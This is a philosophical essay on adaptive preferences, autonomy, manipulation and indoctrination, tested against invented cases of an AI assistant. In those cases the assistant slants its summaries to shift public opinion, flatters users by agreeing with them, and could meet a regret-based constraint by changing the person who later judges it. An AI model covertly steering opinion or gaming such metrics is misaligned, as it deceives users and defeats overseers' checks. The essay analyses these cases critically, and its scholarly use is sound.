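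Elster describes a civilian who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once in the camp, he prefers being a guard to being free, and being free to being a prisoner. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

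The condition can go wrong in both directions. The fox would pass if his longing for grapes faded to indifference, even though he did not notice the change. The labourer who learned to like the city would fail, although Elster thinks we should give more weight to the preferences of someone who has tried both lives. We therefore have to ask what happens to her preferences when she moves back. Applying the condition also requires two rankings, and someone who has been poor since birth may have only one. The critic would then have to estimate how that person would rank things with more options, which brings back the difficulties of the counterfactual baseline.

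Elster has a simpler test for some cases. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free not to, then a lack of alternatives hasn't shaped her desire. He adds that "other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms" may still have shaped it.

### Contented widows and frustrated soldiers

The best-known evidence about adaptation comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whose figures Begon (2015) discusses in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* In India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that sent doctors to whoever complained would have sent most of them to the men. We can't tell from the survey whether the widows were content or just unwilling to complain to a stranger, but either way their answers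 were a bad guide to who needed a doctor.

Sen's remedy is to look at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished. His widows may not fit Elster's fable. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's mechanism is a reaction to the pain of an unfulfilled desire. A widow who grew up expecting to eat last may never have wanted more, so she would have had no desire to give up.

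Contentment can also fall when people's lives improve. In *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army that Elster cites, men were more frustrated about promotion in the services where their chances of it were better. Elster thinks something similar may have happened in the Industrial Revolution. Suppose villagers with village tastes rate their lives at 10. Once they live in a factory town and have acquired town tastes, they rate their lives at 8, because they now want a richer town that they would rate at 12. Someone trying to maximise satisfaction would have kept them in the village. Elster rejects this, because he thinks that freeing people from adaptive preferences can be worth some frustration, and that nobody wants to solve social problems with "vast doses of tranquillisers".

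The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, thinks a change in preferences is a problem only if it leads someone to prefer what she should not, whatever process produced the change. Most adults have given up childhood dreams of becoming a great opera singer or basketball player, often without deciding to, and are better off for it. SEWA, an Indian organisation for self-employed women, made videos to show women their options. Nussbaum argues that if the videos had instead taught women to hide at home or accept beatings, nobody would call the new preferences an improvement.

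Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences by both their content and how people form them. For Khader, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is incompatible with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and if she would probably change it under better conditions. Someone who enters a strict religious order after a comfortable upbringing doesn't meet this definition, because she didn't form her preference in bad conditions.

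### One widow, four comparisons

These accounts give a critic different baselines. The table applies them to a widow who gives most of her food to her children and says she is content with her own share. It includes Begon's proposal, under which a preference does not count as evidence of what people are owed if someone formed it while lacking a minimum level of the central capabilities.

| Account | Baseline | Verdict on the widow |
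|---|---|---|
| Elster | Her ranking if she had wider options | Adaptive if the wider options would reverse her ranking |
| Nussbaum | Preferences compatible with a flourishing life | Set her contentment aside, since nourishment is part of such a life |
| Khader | Flourishing, and what she would want in better conditions | Adaptive if she would probably want more for herself in better conditions |
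| Begon | Preferences formed under just conditions | A bad guide to what widows are owed, but possibly a good guide to her own interests |

Khader points out that if the widow's circumstances are unlikely to change, it may be rational for her to give up food. She may, for instance, care more about her children's health than her own. Begon therefore separates preferences that mislead us about someone's interests from preferences that mislead us about justice. A government can refuse to treat the widow's contentment as evidence that widows need less food without calling her irrational.

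Any baseline of wider options or just conditions describes a world that nobody has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains why it is hard to say how disabled people would fare in a society that treated them justly. People disagree about what justice requires. A person might also fare differently in different just societies, so there may be no fact about how she would fare "under justice". Even if we picked one such society, it would be hard to know how she would fare in it. The same difficulties apply to what the widow would want in a just India.

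Nussbaum's baseline avoids them because she can compare the widow's preference directly with a list of capabilities, but this works only if the list is right.

### Adapting to what one can get

Nearly everyone adapts to what is possible. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, including some that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes. A runner who damages her knee, takes up swimming and comes to love it has adapted to a smaller set of options. She may now rank swimming above running, which would violate Elster's condition, but it would be odd to tell her that her love of swimming isn't really hers. Bruckner would ask how she appraises the preference when she reflects on it.

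This works well for the swimmer, but the appraisal may also have adapted. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, uses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but has learned to want to be obedient. If we ask her to appraise her reluctance, she will condemn it. Her reluctance might nevertheless express her own will better than her appraisal does. (Tests based on a person's approval of her own preferences have a section to themselves.)

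### Disability and testimony

Accounts like Nussbaum's also risk dismissing people's reliable testimony about their own lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that if physical disability means lacking some central capability, such as full use of the senses, the capability approach has to treat a disabled person who values her life as someone who has adapted to a tragedy. Barnes thinks this usually wrongs the disabled person by giving her word less credit than it deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research and testimony have established beyond serious dispute that a great many disabled people lead rich and rewarding lives.

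Barnes would instead distrust preferences that arise from social wrongs, as when a kidnap victim comes to want to stay with the kidnapper. She regards disability as a fact about the person, like sex or sexuality, so she considers people's preferences for their own disabled lives reliable.

Begon agrees that disabled people's preferences usually count, but for another reason. She thinks that most physical disabilities don't in themselves remove a central capability. Barnes quotes a deafblind writer who describes a world built out of touch, and Begon thinks that this is a full use of the senses. Others designed society for people who hear, and this explains much of what deaf people lack, such as suitable schools and jobs. But Begon accepts that severe paralysis or chronic pain removes central capabilities, whatever society does. She would exclude the preferences of people with these conditions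 when deciding what everyone is owed, though she doesn't think this implies that they are irrational.

Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that the common accounts of adaptive preferences, whether based on autonomy or well-being, don't support blanket dismissals of disabled people's views. A critic would have to show what went wrong in particular cases.

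The warning matters for claims of mass manipulation. In the invented country, a critic who dismissed all supporters of road pricing as victims of the assistant would dismiss millions who would probably have supported the policy anyway. She could reasonably doubt a supporter's claim that the assistant made no difference to him, because he has no experience of the last two years without it. But he is still the best authority on whether he supports road pricing and on what he thinks his reasons are.

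### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn thinks Elster has found a real wrong but can't say what it is. Elster says adaptation undermines autonomy, but then describes autonomy as a "mere residual", whatever is left after removing the wants that bad mechanisms have shaped. This is circular, since autonomy was supposed to explain why those mechanisms are bad.

Colburn also rejects Elster's ways of separating adaptation from character planning. Calling adaptation causal doesn't help, because character planning has causes too. Calling it unconscious doesn't help either, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without a conscious decision. Meta-preferences can be as suspect as any other preference, as Friedman's example of the wife shows.

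His own answer is covert influence. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while it is hidden from her. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame pictures of ice cream during a film and the audience then wants ice cream. A viewer who learned about the pictures might still want ice cream, but she would either have her own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour if he realises he believes it only because he can't reach them. Character planning isn't covert, because the planner knows what she is doing.

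This explains the fox's case well, but it doesn't seem to cover all adaptation. A woman may know that she lost interest in opera because she could no longer afford the tickets, and remain uninterested. The explanation is still correct even though she knows it. Colburn could reply that there is nothing wrong with her preference. But then the problem with adaptive preferences is that their explanation is hidden, and a lack of options is only one of many explanations that can be hidden. He also admits that his argument will not persuade anyone who rejects his idea of autonomy, which is deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly.

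### An outsider's idea of the good

Nussbaum's account avoids questions about hidden causes, but it relies on somebody's view of what is worth wanting. She hopes that people from many cultures can agree on a list of central capabilities. But if some of them reject an item, her theory seems to discount their rejection as a preference for the wrong thing. The list then rests on the agreement of people who already accept it.

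Nussbaum has a good reply to anyone who thinks a test of process would be neutral. People who approve of the SEWA videos because they give women more information also rely on a view about what the women will do with it. Her list is also meant to settle which opportunities people should have, rather than what they must do with them, so a government that makes sure everyone can eat well doesn't have to forbid fasting.

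Begon tries to remove the circularity by asking whether people have had a capability, not whether they value it. On her account, only women who have had a real chance to earn their own living get a say in whether that chance belongs on the list of capabilities, even if they rejected it. This is fairer, but somebody still has to decide which opportunities a person must have had before her opinion counts. Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if the person would probably change it under better conditions. This gives the person more say, but a critic usually has to predict her answer before she has lived in those conditions.

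### Road pricing and the options drivers think they have

The assistant in the invented country changed what people thought about road pricing, but not what they could do. Drivers had the same roads, buses and votes before and after. Elster's condition compares a person's rankings under two sets of options. Here there is only one set, so the condition allows any change of mind, however it came about. Supporters also knew they were free to oppose the policy, so their support isn't adaptive by his test of freedom.

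Nussbaum's account is no more helpful, because people can flourish whether they support road pricing or oppose it. Khader's account requires the preference to conflict with flourishing, so it doesn't apply either. Colburn's test applies because it doesn't depend on a change in options. By that test, the assistant's influence was covert if it persuaded people only because they mistook its slanted summaries for neutral ones.

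The assistant could produce adaptive preferences by misleading people about their options, without changing the options themselves. Elster notes that people may adapt to what they perceive as possible. If the assistant falsely told everyone that the government had already signed a contract for road pricing, opponents might accept the policy and come to like it. They would be like a fox who gives up on grapes he could easily have reached. The critic has a strong case here because she can point to a false statement about people's options and a change of preference that relied on it.

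### When the human tutors disappear

Now suppose that 200,000 families in the same country pay for private lessons. In a poll, 70% say they would prefer a human tutor to an AI one at equal cost. A company then sells AI lessons very cheaply, and after five years almost no human tutors are left. Pollsters ask the same families again, and 80% now prefer the AI tutor. At most 20% can still prefer a human tutor, so at least half of the families, 100,000, must have switched from preferring a human tutor to preferring an AI one.

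The options have changed, so Elster's condition applies, and these families break it. There are several possible reasons. The AI tutors may have improved, so that the families are now ranking a different product. The families may have tried AI lessons for the first time and found them better than they expected. Or they may have got used to a loss. To find out, researchers could bring human tutors back to randomly chosen towns for a year and then ask again. If the preference for AI tutors fell in those towns and stayed at 80% elsewhere, that would suggest resignation, although some parents might have forgotten what human tutors were good at. If preferences stayed the same everywhere, learning would be more likely, though habit would still be possible.

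The experiment would tell us less about the children, because an eleven-year-old who has only ever had an AI tutor has no earlier ranking to reverse. In a decade she may be one of the parents pollsters survey.

Under the other accounts, the judgment depends on what the families have lost. If pupils learn as much as before and form attachments to teachers and friends at school, Nussbaum and Khader would have little reason to call the new preference adaptive in a troubling sense. If pupils learn less, and parents in poor districts say they are satisfied because they have stopped expecting more, the case begins to resemble that of the widows.

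### Who narrowed the options, and why

Even if the families' preference is adaptive, it doesn't follow that anyone manipulated them. Elster distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to want what you want them to want. Elster replies that resignation may benefit rulers, but people resign themselves because frustration is painful. He also thinks rulers can induce such attitudes only when they aren't trying to.

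That may be true of a ruler who preaches contentment, but it is less convincing when someone controls the options. Suppose the company bought the tutoring agencies and closed them, expecting parents to accept what was left and eventually to prefer it. The company wouldn't need to say anything to the parents. It would be using their tendency to adapt as a means of changing what they want, and the plan might fail if they found out. A critic would have good grounds to call this collective manipulation on Colburn's idea of covert influence or on Klenk's definition, since the method would not show parents any reason to prefer AI lessons. On Goodin's definition, she would still have to show that the company deceived the parents.

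If the tutors instead left for better-paid work, the same poll results would show adaptation without manipulation. The families might have suffered a real loss, but nobody would have tried to change what they wanted. If the government had ended free tutoring in poor districts to save money while richer families kept theirs, the critic would be complaining of injustice and wouldn't have to prove that officials meant to change anyone's preferences.

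So to support a charge of collective manipulation, a critic needs evidence that people's options shrank, or seemed to, and that their preferences changed as a result. She also needs evidence that someone narrowed or misrepresented the options to change those preferences or, on a definition like Klenk's, without caring whether people had reasons to change them. Even without evidence of this, she can answer a minister who says that parents in poor districts are happy with what they have. If the parents' satisfaction would disappear when the tutors came back, it doesn't count for much, and the minister would have to defend the cut by how well their children are learning.

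## Tests of how a person came to want something

Bringing back the human tutors would show what parents want when they have the choice, but not whether they came to want AI lessons in an acceptable way. Many complaints about manipulation are about that second question. A process test evaluates a preference by how it formed, whatever its content. A critic of the assistant in the invented country can therefore use one without saying whether road pricing is a good idea or how many people ought to support it.

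Most process tests come from philosophical work on personal autonomy, or self-government. Nobody in this debate thinks autonomous people invent their own values. John Christman begins *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by granting that no one is self-made, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, nobody would have autonomy if it meant creating one's desires from nothing. A theory of autonomy therefore has to distinguish influences that leave a person in charge of herself from those that don't.

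### Wanting to want something

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. Two addicts may crave and take the same drug. One hates his craving and wishes a different desire moved him to act, while the other is glad of his craving and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought the contented addict takes the drug of his own free will and the reluctant one does not. He was writing about freedom of the will, but writers on autonomy adopted his idea as a model of self-government, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. On this model a preference is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection.

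Marta, a commuter in the invented country, opposed road pricing two years ago and now supports it. She is pleased with the change because she wants to be someone who puts clean air before her own convenience. By Frankfurt's test, her support is her own. Applying the test requires an honest answer from Marta but no control group.

Her answer is hard to interpret because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out, identifying with a desire can mean either admitting that one has it or approving of it. An addict can admit to a craving that controls him, and most people have traits that are plainly theirs, such as a quick temper, without approving of them.

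Asking whether Marta approves of her support also leads to a regress. She approves because she admires people who put clean air first. Suppose the assistant taught her to admire them by praising them whenever the subject came up. Then her approval has the same origin as the preference it is supposed to justify. We could ask whether she approves of her admiration, but that attitude has a history too, and so does the next one, so we never reach an attitude that nobody influenced.

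According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first replied that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment. Later he said that it ends when she is satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. This fairly describes how people stop questioning their motives, but thorough conditioning also leaves people without restlessness. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. De Marco and Cyr report in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that he held that how autonomous a choice is doesn't depend on the origin of the conditions that led to it.

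### Adding the person's history

Most other defenders of endorsement gave up that last claim. Gerald Dworkin required a person's endorsement to be procedurally independent, meaning that nobody has interfered with her reflection by such means as hypnosis, deception or subliminal suggestion. She doesn't have to want an independent life, so a monk who vows obedience after careful thought passes the test.

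Dworkin's requirement stops the regress because we no longer ask Marta about ever higher attitudes, but about how her reflection went. But the requirement needs a list of forbidden means, and putting "manipulation" on that list doesn't help a critic who wants to know what manipulation is. Dworkin recognised that the task is to separate influences that subvert people's critical faculties from influences that improve them. He later stopped requiring that a person endorse her desires and asked only that she be able to question whether she identifies with them.

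Christman put the history of the desire at the centre. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in plainer words are these:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

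To be "minimally rational" in Christman's sense, a person must be free of manifest inconsistencies, but she need not have all the facts or have examined all her goals.

To apply the test to Marta, we would show her how the assistant influenced her. Suppose its answers about road pricing began with shorter queues and left the cost to low-paid drivers until the end, where few people read it. If she says she would have looked for the arguments against road pricing had she noticed this, her support for it fails the test. If she says she would have put the points in the same order herself, her support passes, provided nothing has impaired her judgement. An adult student's enjoyment of poetry, learned from a demanding teacher, will usually pass too, so the test can distinguish some teaching from some manipulation.

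Christman's test can also be too strict. A woman may love speaking French and hate the boarding school that forced it on her. She would have resisted the process, so Christman's wording implies that she isn't autonomous in her love of French, which seems harsh. He later based his account on "non-alienation", which Quante (2012) discusses in *Autonomous by default*. Roughly, the woman passes if she can reflect on how she came to love French without feeling that the love is foreign to her.

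A desire produced by strong conditioning may pass even this test. Robert Young held that we are autonomous if we still identify with a desire after learning how socialisation produced it. Christman objects that fierce conditioning could make someone go on identifying with the desire even then. He adds that manipulators could give a person an entirely coherent life plan, so consistency over a lifetime doesn't rule out manipulation either. His own account relies on the second condition to exclude such cases. But we can't find out whether something has inhibited a person's reflection just by asking her, and to judge this an observer needs a view of what normal reflection is like.

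Alfred Mele's best-known examples test whether a person's responsibility depends on how they came to have their values. Chuck enjoys killing people. Years ago he had mixed feelings about cruelty and freely set out to get rid of them. Sally is exceptionally kind until a team of psychologists erases her values in her sleep and implants Chuck's. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, reflects on it, finds that it fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Sally endorses her desire as fully as Chuck endorses his, yet many people think only Chuck is responsible for what he did.

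Christman's test should explain the difference, but its result depends on which Sally we ask. The kind Sally who went to bed would have strongly resisted the psychologists, while the Sally who woke up might thank them. Bob and his conspiracy theories raised the same difficulty. If we always ask the earlier self, we condemn many ordinary changes. A man who loved his freedom at twenty might have resisted anything that would turn him into a contented father at forty.

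### From neuroscientists to ordinary upbringing

Derk Pereboom used cases like Sally's to argue that nobody is morally responsible for anything in the sense that would make them deserve blame. He was arguing against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In his four-case argument, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In every case Plum responds to reasons and approves of his own motives, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. The counterparts in the last column are invented.

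| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | A counterpart for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason | A device makes her care more about clean air each time she thinks about road pricing |
| 2 | Manipulators programmed him long ago to reason this way | A company designed her character so that she would one day favour road pricing |
| 3 | His society instilled selfish habits in him | Every school and newspaper in her country praised road pricing |
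| 4 | He had an ordinary life in a deterministic world | She picked up her view from the usual mixture of family, school and news |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases matters to responsibility, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He says the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in all four cases.

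Philosophers who reject the conclusion reply in two main ways. One, the hard-line reply, holds that Plum is responsible in every case. Michael McKenna starts with the ordinary Plum, about whom an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny responsibility, and works back to the Plum manipulated by neuroscientists, arguing that we should keep the same open mind about him. He also mentions people who change radically without planning to, such as new parents and religious converts, whom we still treat as responsible. In *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014), McKenna concedes that the judgement he is resisting is attractive.

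The soft-line reply is that the cases differ in some relevant way. One candidate is that another agent planned the result. But Mele and others also imagine a freak electromagnetic storm that changes a woman, whom De Marco and Cyr call Natalie, just as Sally was changed. If Natalie isn't responsible, planning can't be the relevant difference. Another candidate is that the manipulators bypassed the victim's capacity to assess her own values. This explains Sally and Natalie, but not Mele's Ernie. A goddess creates Ernie as a zygote, knowing that in thirty years he will do exactly what she wants, and a zygote has no capacities for her to bypass.

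Those who look for a difference also disagree about where it lies. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom reports that Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in the second case even though someone intentionally determined what he would do. In *The Soft-line Solution*, Demetriou objects that the cases can be read in several ways and that McKenna's hard line doesn't deal with all of them.

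The baseline problem has the same structure as Pereboom's manipulation argument. It starts with influence that almost everyone condemns, but ordinary upbringing has the same features. We can then condemn all influence, excuse all of it, or look for a difference that matters. A critic can't reject the comparison just because assistants only make opinions more likely, while Pereboom's neuroscientists determine Plum's decision. If there had been a small chance that Plum would faint instead of deciding to kill, most people would judge him the same way.

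But Pereboom asks whether to blame Plum, while the critic of the assistant asks whether the company wronged anyone. Someone who takes the hard line can blame Plum for the killing and the neuroscientists for what they did to him. Natalie's change may be as alien to her as Sally's is to Sally, yet no one has wronged Natalie. So the fact that somebody planned the change may be irrelevant to whether Marta's support is her own and still be essential to a complaint against the company.

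### Can a manipulated person still govern herself?

Sarah Buss separated these questions in a 2005 article, *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons*. She argues that people can be manipulated or deceived and still govern themselves, whereas many philosophers say manipulation and deception are wrong because they prevent this. In her view, a deceived person still weighs reasons as she sees them and acts on her conclusion, and the deceiver is counting on her to do so. She doesn't know some relevant facts, or what is causing her to feel as she does, but everyone is in this position nearly all the time, and we don't conclude that nobody governs himself. If Marta never learns what road pricing costs low-paid drivers, her ability to decide is the same whether the assistant hid the figures or nobody ever collected them.

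Buss also discusses seduction, in which people use charm, timing and some concealment. Many who have fallen in love this way are glad of it, and a person who values her autonomy needn't want a life without such influence. Buss thinks manipulation can still be wrong, but that the explanation must then be something other than a loss of self-government.

I think the best answer accepts much of this. Stephen Darwall distinguishes several kinds of autonomy. Marta has agential autonomy if her behaviour is a genuine action of hers, and rational autonomy if she acts on what she believes are the weightiest reasons. She can keep both while a company decides which reasons she hears about. But people also have a claim not to have others secretly steer their decisions, and that claim doesn't depend on whether the steering damages their ability to decide. Similarly, a burglar who breaks in but takes and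 damages nothing has still wronged the owner. On this view, it matters whether the figures were missing by accident or because somebody hid them.

If the company wronged Marta without making her any less self-governing, the critic can complain about the company but can't discount Marta's vote. Buss's argument is more convincing for slanted summaries than for Sally, whose own standards for weighing reasons disappeared overnight.

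Buss later went further, and *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* reports that she and Peter Railton take the regress as a reason to stop explaining autonomy by deliberation or endorsement. The paper instead defends a theory based on deliberation, which locates a person's autonomy in her nature as a being who reflects rationally.

### Tests written for AI systems

Researchers who design or criticise AI systems have adapted these ideas, sometimes without settling the older disputes. In the essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann judges whether a change of values is legitimate by how it happens. She argues that it is legitimate to the degree that the person determines it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it along the way.

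Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something in the music, so he goes to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches what a recommender system suggests and is obsessed within weeks. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate, while Finley's has features of both.

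Since self-determination comes in degrees, Ammann can place Finley somewhere in the middle, as many of us would. But the regress applies to Daniel, whose suspicion that jazz was worth the effort presumably came partly from his jazz-loving friend. The ability to stop is a better safeguard, and outsiders can check for it by looking at a system's settings. But it protects only people who want to stop, and Believer Bob doesn't want to, though he can turn off the conspiracy theories whenever he likes.

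Ammann argues that a system can also wrong people by preventing legitimate change, which the older tests mostly leave out. She worries about systems that fix on a crude version of what someone values and pursue it efficiently, so that the person never meets anything that might revise it. Suppose the assistant in the invented country had learned that drivers rate its answers more highly when it agrees with them. It would tell opponents of road pricing what they already think, and some who would have changed their minds after hearing a good argument would never hear one. If support stayed at 40%, there would be nothing for Christman's test to examine, because no new desire would have developed. To show that the assistant blocked a change, a critic would need evidence of what people would otherwise have come to think, such as the 43% group, or records of users who asked for opposing arguments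 and didn't get them.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, appeal to what people want for their own preferences. These wants include meta-preferences, like those of Elster's Stoics, and preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. For example, Marta might welcome a change of mind that came from good arguments but object to the same change if it came from flattery.

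This gives people more say than a standard chosen by philosophers. Many theories judge a person's interests by what she would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that this ideal is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. For those people, the 50% group has no special authority.

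Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to feeds. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recommender that gradually taught him to like them would help him, but a rule against changing his natural tastes would forbid it. They suggest that a system could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers.

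Asking for consent beforehand at least ensures that the influence in question didn't produce the consent. But it assumes that the system can predict its effects on an individual. Few people would also want a warning before every answer about transport policy. Ashton and Franklin concede, too, that a recommender could target people's meta-preferences. After a year of being praised for her open mind, Marta might agree to anything the assistant described as a new perspective.

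Kanwal and Tran, whose budget for influence came up earlier, also propose a constraint they call reflective endorsement. Let $\tau$ be the whole course of a person's dealings with the system, $\theta_T$ her preferences at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ her dissatisfaction when she looks back. The system must satisfy

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\,\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most regret anyone is willing to tolerate. Suppose the limit is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Looking back, Marta rates her dissatisfaction at 1, but two years ago she would have rated the same course of events at 8. The system passes, because the constraint consults only the later Marta.

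The system can therefore meet the constraint by changing the person who will judge it. It would do so if Bob became a believer and looked back happily on his conversion, and also if it had left him alone. The constraint may even reward concealment. If developers measured regret by asking users, an assistant that admitted its slant in the final month would probably score worse than one that kept quiet.

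Kanwal and Tran mention measuring endorsement over a period instead of at the end. That would catch some sudden conversions, but a person could approve of a gradual one every month. Von Weizsäcker's driver was happy with each reform and ended up with the one she had originally ranked last. Their other constraints help more. The limit on influence restricts how far the system can move $\theta_T$, although it also needs a baseline. Another requires that the factual errors behind people's preferences not be expected to grow. It would rule out Bob's conspiracy theories because they are false, whether or not he endorses them. A summary that contains only true statements in a slanted order might still satisfy this constraint.

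### From one person to ten million

All these tests examine one person at a time. The obvious way to extend them is to count the people who would object. Researchers could explain to supporters of road pricing how the assistant ordered its arguments and ask whether they would have resisted. If 8% of the country's 4.6 million supporters objected, that would be 368,000 people. The critic could say that this is more than the net 300,000 whom the assistant seems to have won over, while the company could say that 92% of supporters don't mind.

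Neither figure measures how many people were manipulated. Some objectors would have supported road pricing anyway and just dislike slanted summaries, while some people who don't mind the slant may hold their opinion only because of it. Anyone the assistant turned against road pricing isn't in the sample. The researchers' explanation also influences people, since they could describe the same answer as having "put the main benefits first" or "buried the costs". Someone would have to decide how many people must object before the electorate as a whole, rather than some of its members, has a complaint. One per cent might be enough to change a referendum, and a majority might never object to anything.

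A count also assumes that people know themselves better than they do. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman writes that most people seem unable to achieve the self-knowledge his own kind of theory assumes, and he treats this as a problem for the theory.

A critic could instead look for a feature of the process that everyone went through, by asking whether users could find out which way the assistant leaned, whether they could change its slant, and whether the slant's effect depended on their not knowing about it. To help answer the last question, researchers could tell a random half of new users about the slant before they started. The whole effect depended on ignorance if support in that half ended at 43%, the same as among people without the assistant, and none of the effect did if support reached 46%.

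Even a result of 46% wouldn't completely clear the company, because people may hear a disclosure and not use it, as Halpern's terminally ill patients perhaps did. But a result of 43% would be strong evidence against the company, even if the researchers didn't know which individuals the assistant had persuaded.

Some faults exist only in a population as a whole. Marta, like most people, checks her opinions by arguing with friends. If nearly all her friends use the same assistant, they have heard the same arguments in the same order and will seldom raise the objection she needs. Nothing has impaired anyone's judgement, and each of them might pass every test described so far. Patricia Greenspan distinguishes manipulation that wrongs the person manipulated from manipulation that makes a group's interactions objectionable in themselves. The friends' conversations fit the second description better,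 although it is hard to say how varied their sources ought to have been.

An electorate might also have preferences about how its opinion forms. A company or a political party has procedures for adopting and reviewing values, so it makes some sense to ask whether it would endorse how it got them. Ten million adults have no shared view of this kind until they vote on one. They could hold a referendum on whether assistants must reveal their leanings on public questions, and the result would be a preference-change preference for the whole country. If they voted now, the assistant would already have had two years to influence the result. A vote before its launch would have avoided that, but the newspapers that reported on the campaign would still have influenced the result.

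## Schools, laws and the state's part in forming preferences

Adults can vote on an assistant before its launch, but nobody can consult children before school influences them. Children start school at five or six, long before they can judge a curriculum, and they later judge it with abilities and tastes that the school helped to form. Tests based on consent, or on what a person would have resisted, therefore work badly for children. Many children resist learning to read, and many adults are content with the narrow education they received.

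Hardly anyone thinks that every school manipulates its pupils. Critics who object to only some schooling usually call that kind indoctrination, so they need to explain what indoctrination is.

### What makes teaching indoctrination

Philosophers of education have defined indoctrination by the teacher's aim, by what she teaches, by how she teaches it and by the result.

Definitions based on aims cover a teacher who intends her pupils to hold a belief whatever the evidence, but not one who grew up with a false doctrine and thinks she is teaching facts.

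The most popular content-based definition of indoctrination is teaching an ideology, meaning a set of connected values and rigid beliefs about how the world is or should be. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, objects that on this definition, teaching children why democracy is just would also be indoctrination. One could reserve the word for teaching false or unjustified ideologies, but people who accuse one another of indoctrination usually disagree about which ideologies those are.

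Indoctrination can be defined by its method, as getting pupils to believe things without enabling them to evaluate those beliefs rationally. But a religious school may teach its pupils arguments for God's existence and rebuttals to the usual objections. Many people would still say that the school had indoctrinated these pupils, even though they can defend their beliefs well. Ranalli adds that teachers sometimes have to bypass children's reason, because nobody can learn to think critically without first accepting some principles of reasoning without question.

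In 2009, Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena defined indoctrination by its results, as teaching that produces closed-minded belief. Siegel (2009) reports in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* that they call a belief closed-minded if the person can't or won't give due regard to reasons against it because she is too attached to its being true. Closed-mindedness comes in degrees, and people can recover from it. Callan and Arena think the teacher does wrong by exploiting "the asymmetry of power between teacher and learner", a phrase quoted on a Pomona College page. Their definition covers sincere teachers and religious schools if their pupils end up closed-minded.

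Siegel also defines indoctrination by its results, but he thinks closed-mindedness is a symptom of a more basic habit of believing without regard to evidence. Suppose a man in the invented country believes whatever the AI assistant tells him, and would drop his support for road pricing tomorrow if its answers changed. He isn't attached to the belief, so he isn't closed-minded. Callan and Arena treat credulity as a separate fault, so they wouldn't call him indoctrinated. Siegel's definition could include him, provided the assistant had encouraged the habit.

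Definitions based on results give a critic something to measure without a control group. She could show supporters of road pricing a strong argument against it that they had not heard and see whether they take it seriously. But she would need a standard for how seriously they should take it. Ranalli gives the example of pupils who believe dogmatically that the Earth is round and have never met flat-earthers' arguments. Few people would say their teachers had wronged them. In *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), Ranalli locates the fault in lessons that teach pupils it is reprehensible even to consider the alternatives seriously, so a school could indoctrinate pupils with something true.

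Most of these definitions involve one teacher and one pupil. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) instead proposes looking at a whole system in which people with authority help to produce or reinforce closed minds. This suits a claim about a population better, because a child may become closed-minded when school, parents and AI tutor all dismiss the same objections, even if none of them would have had that effect alone.

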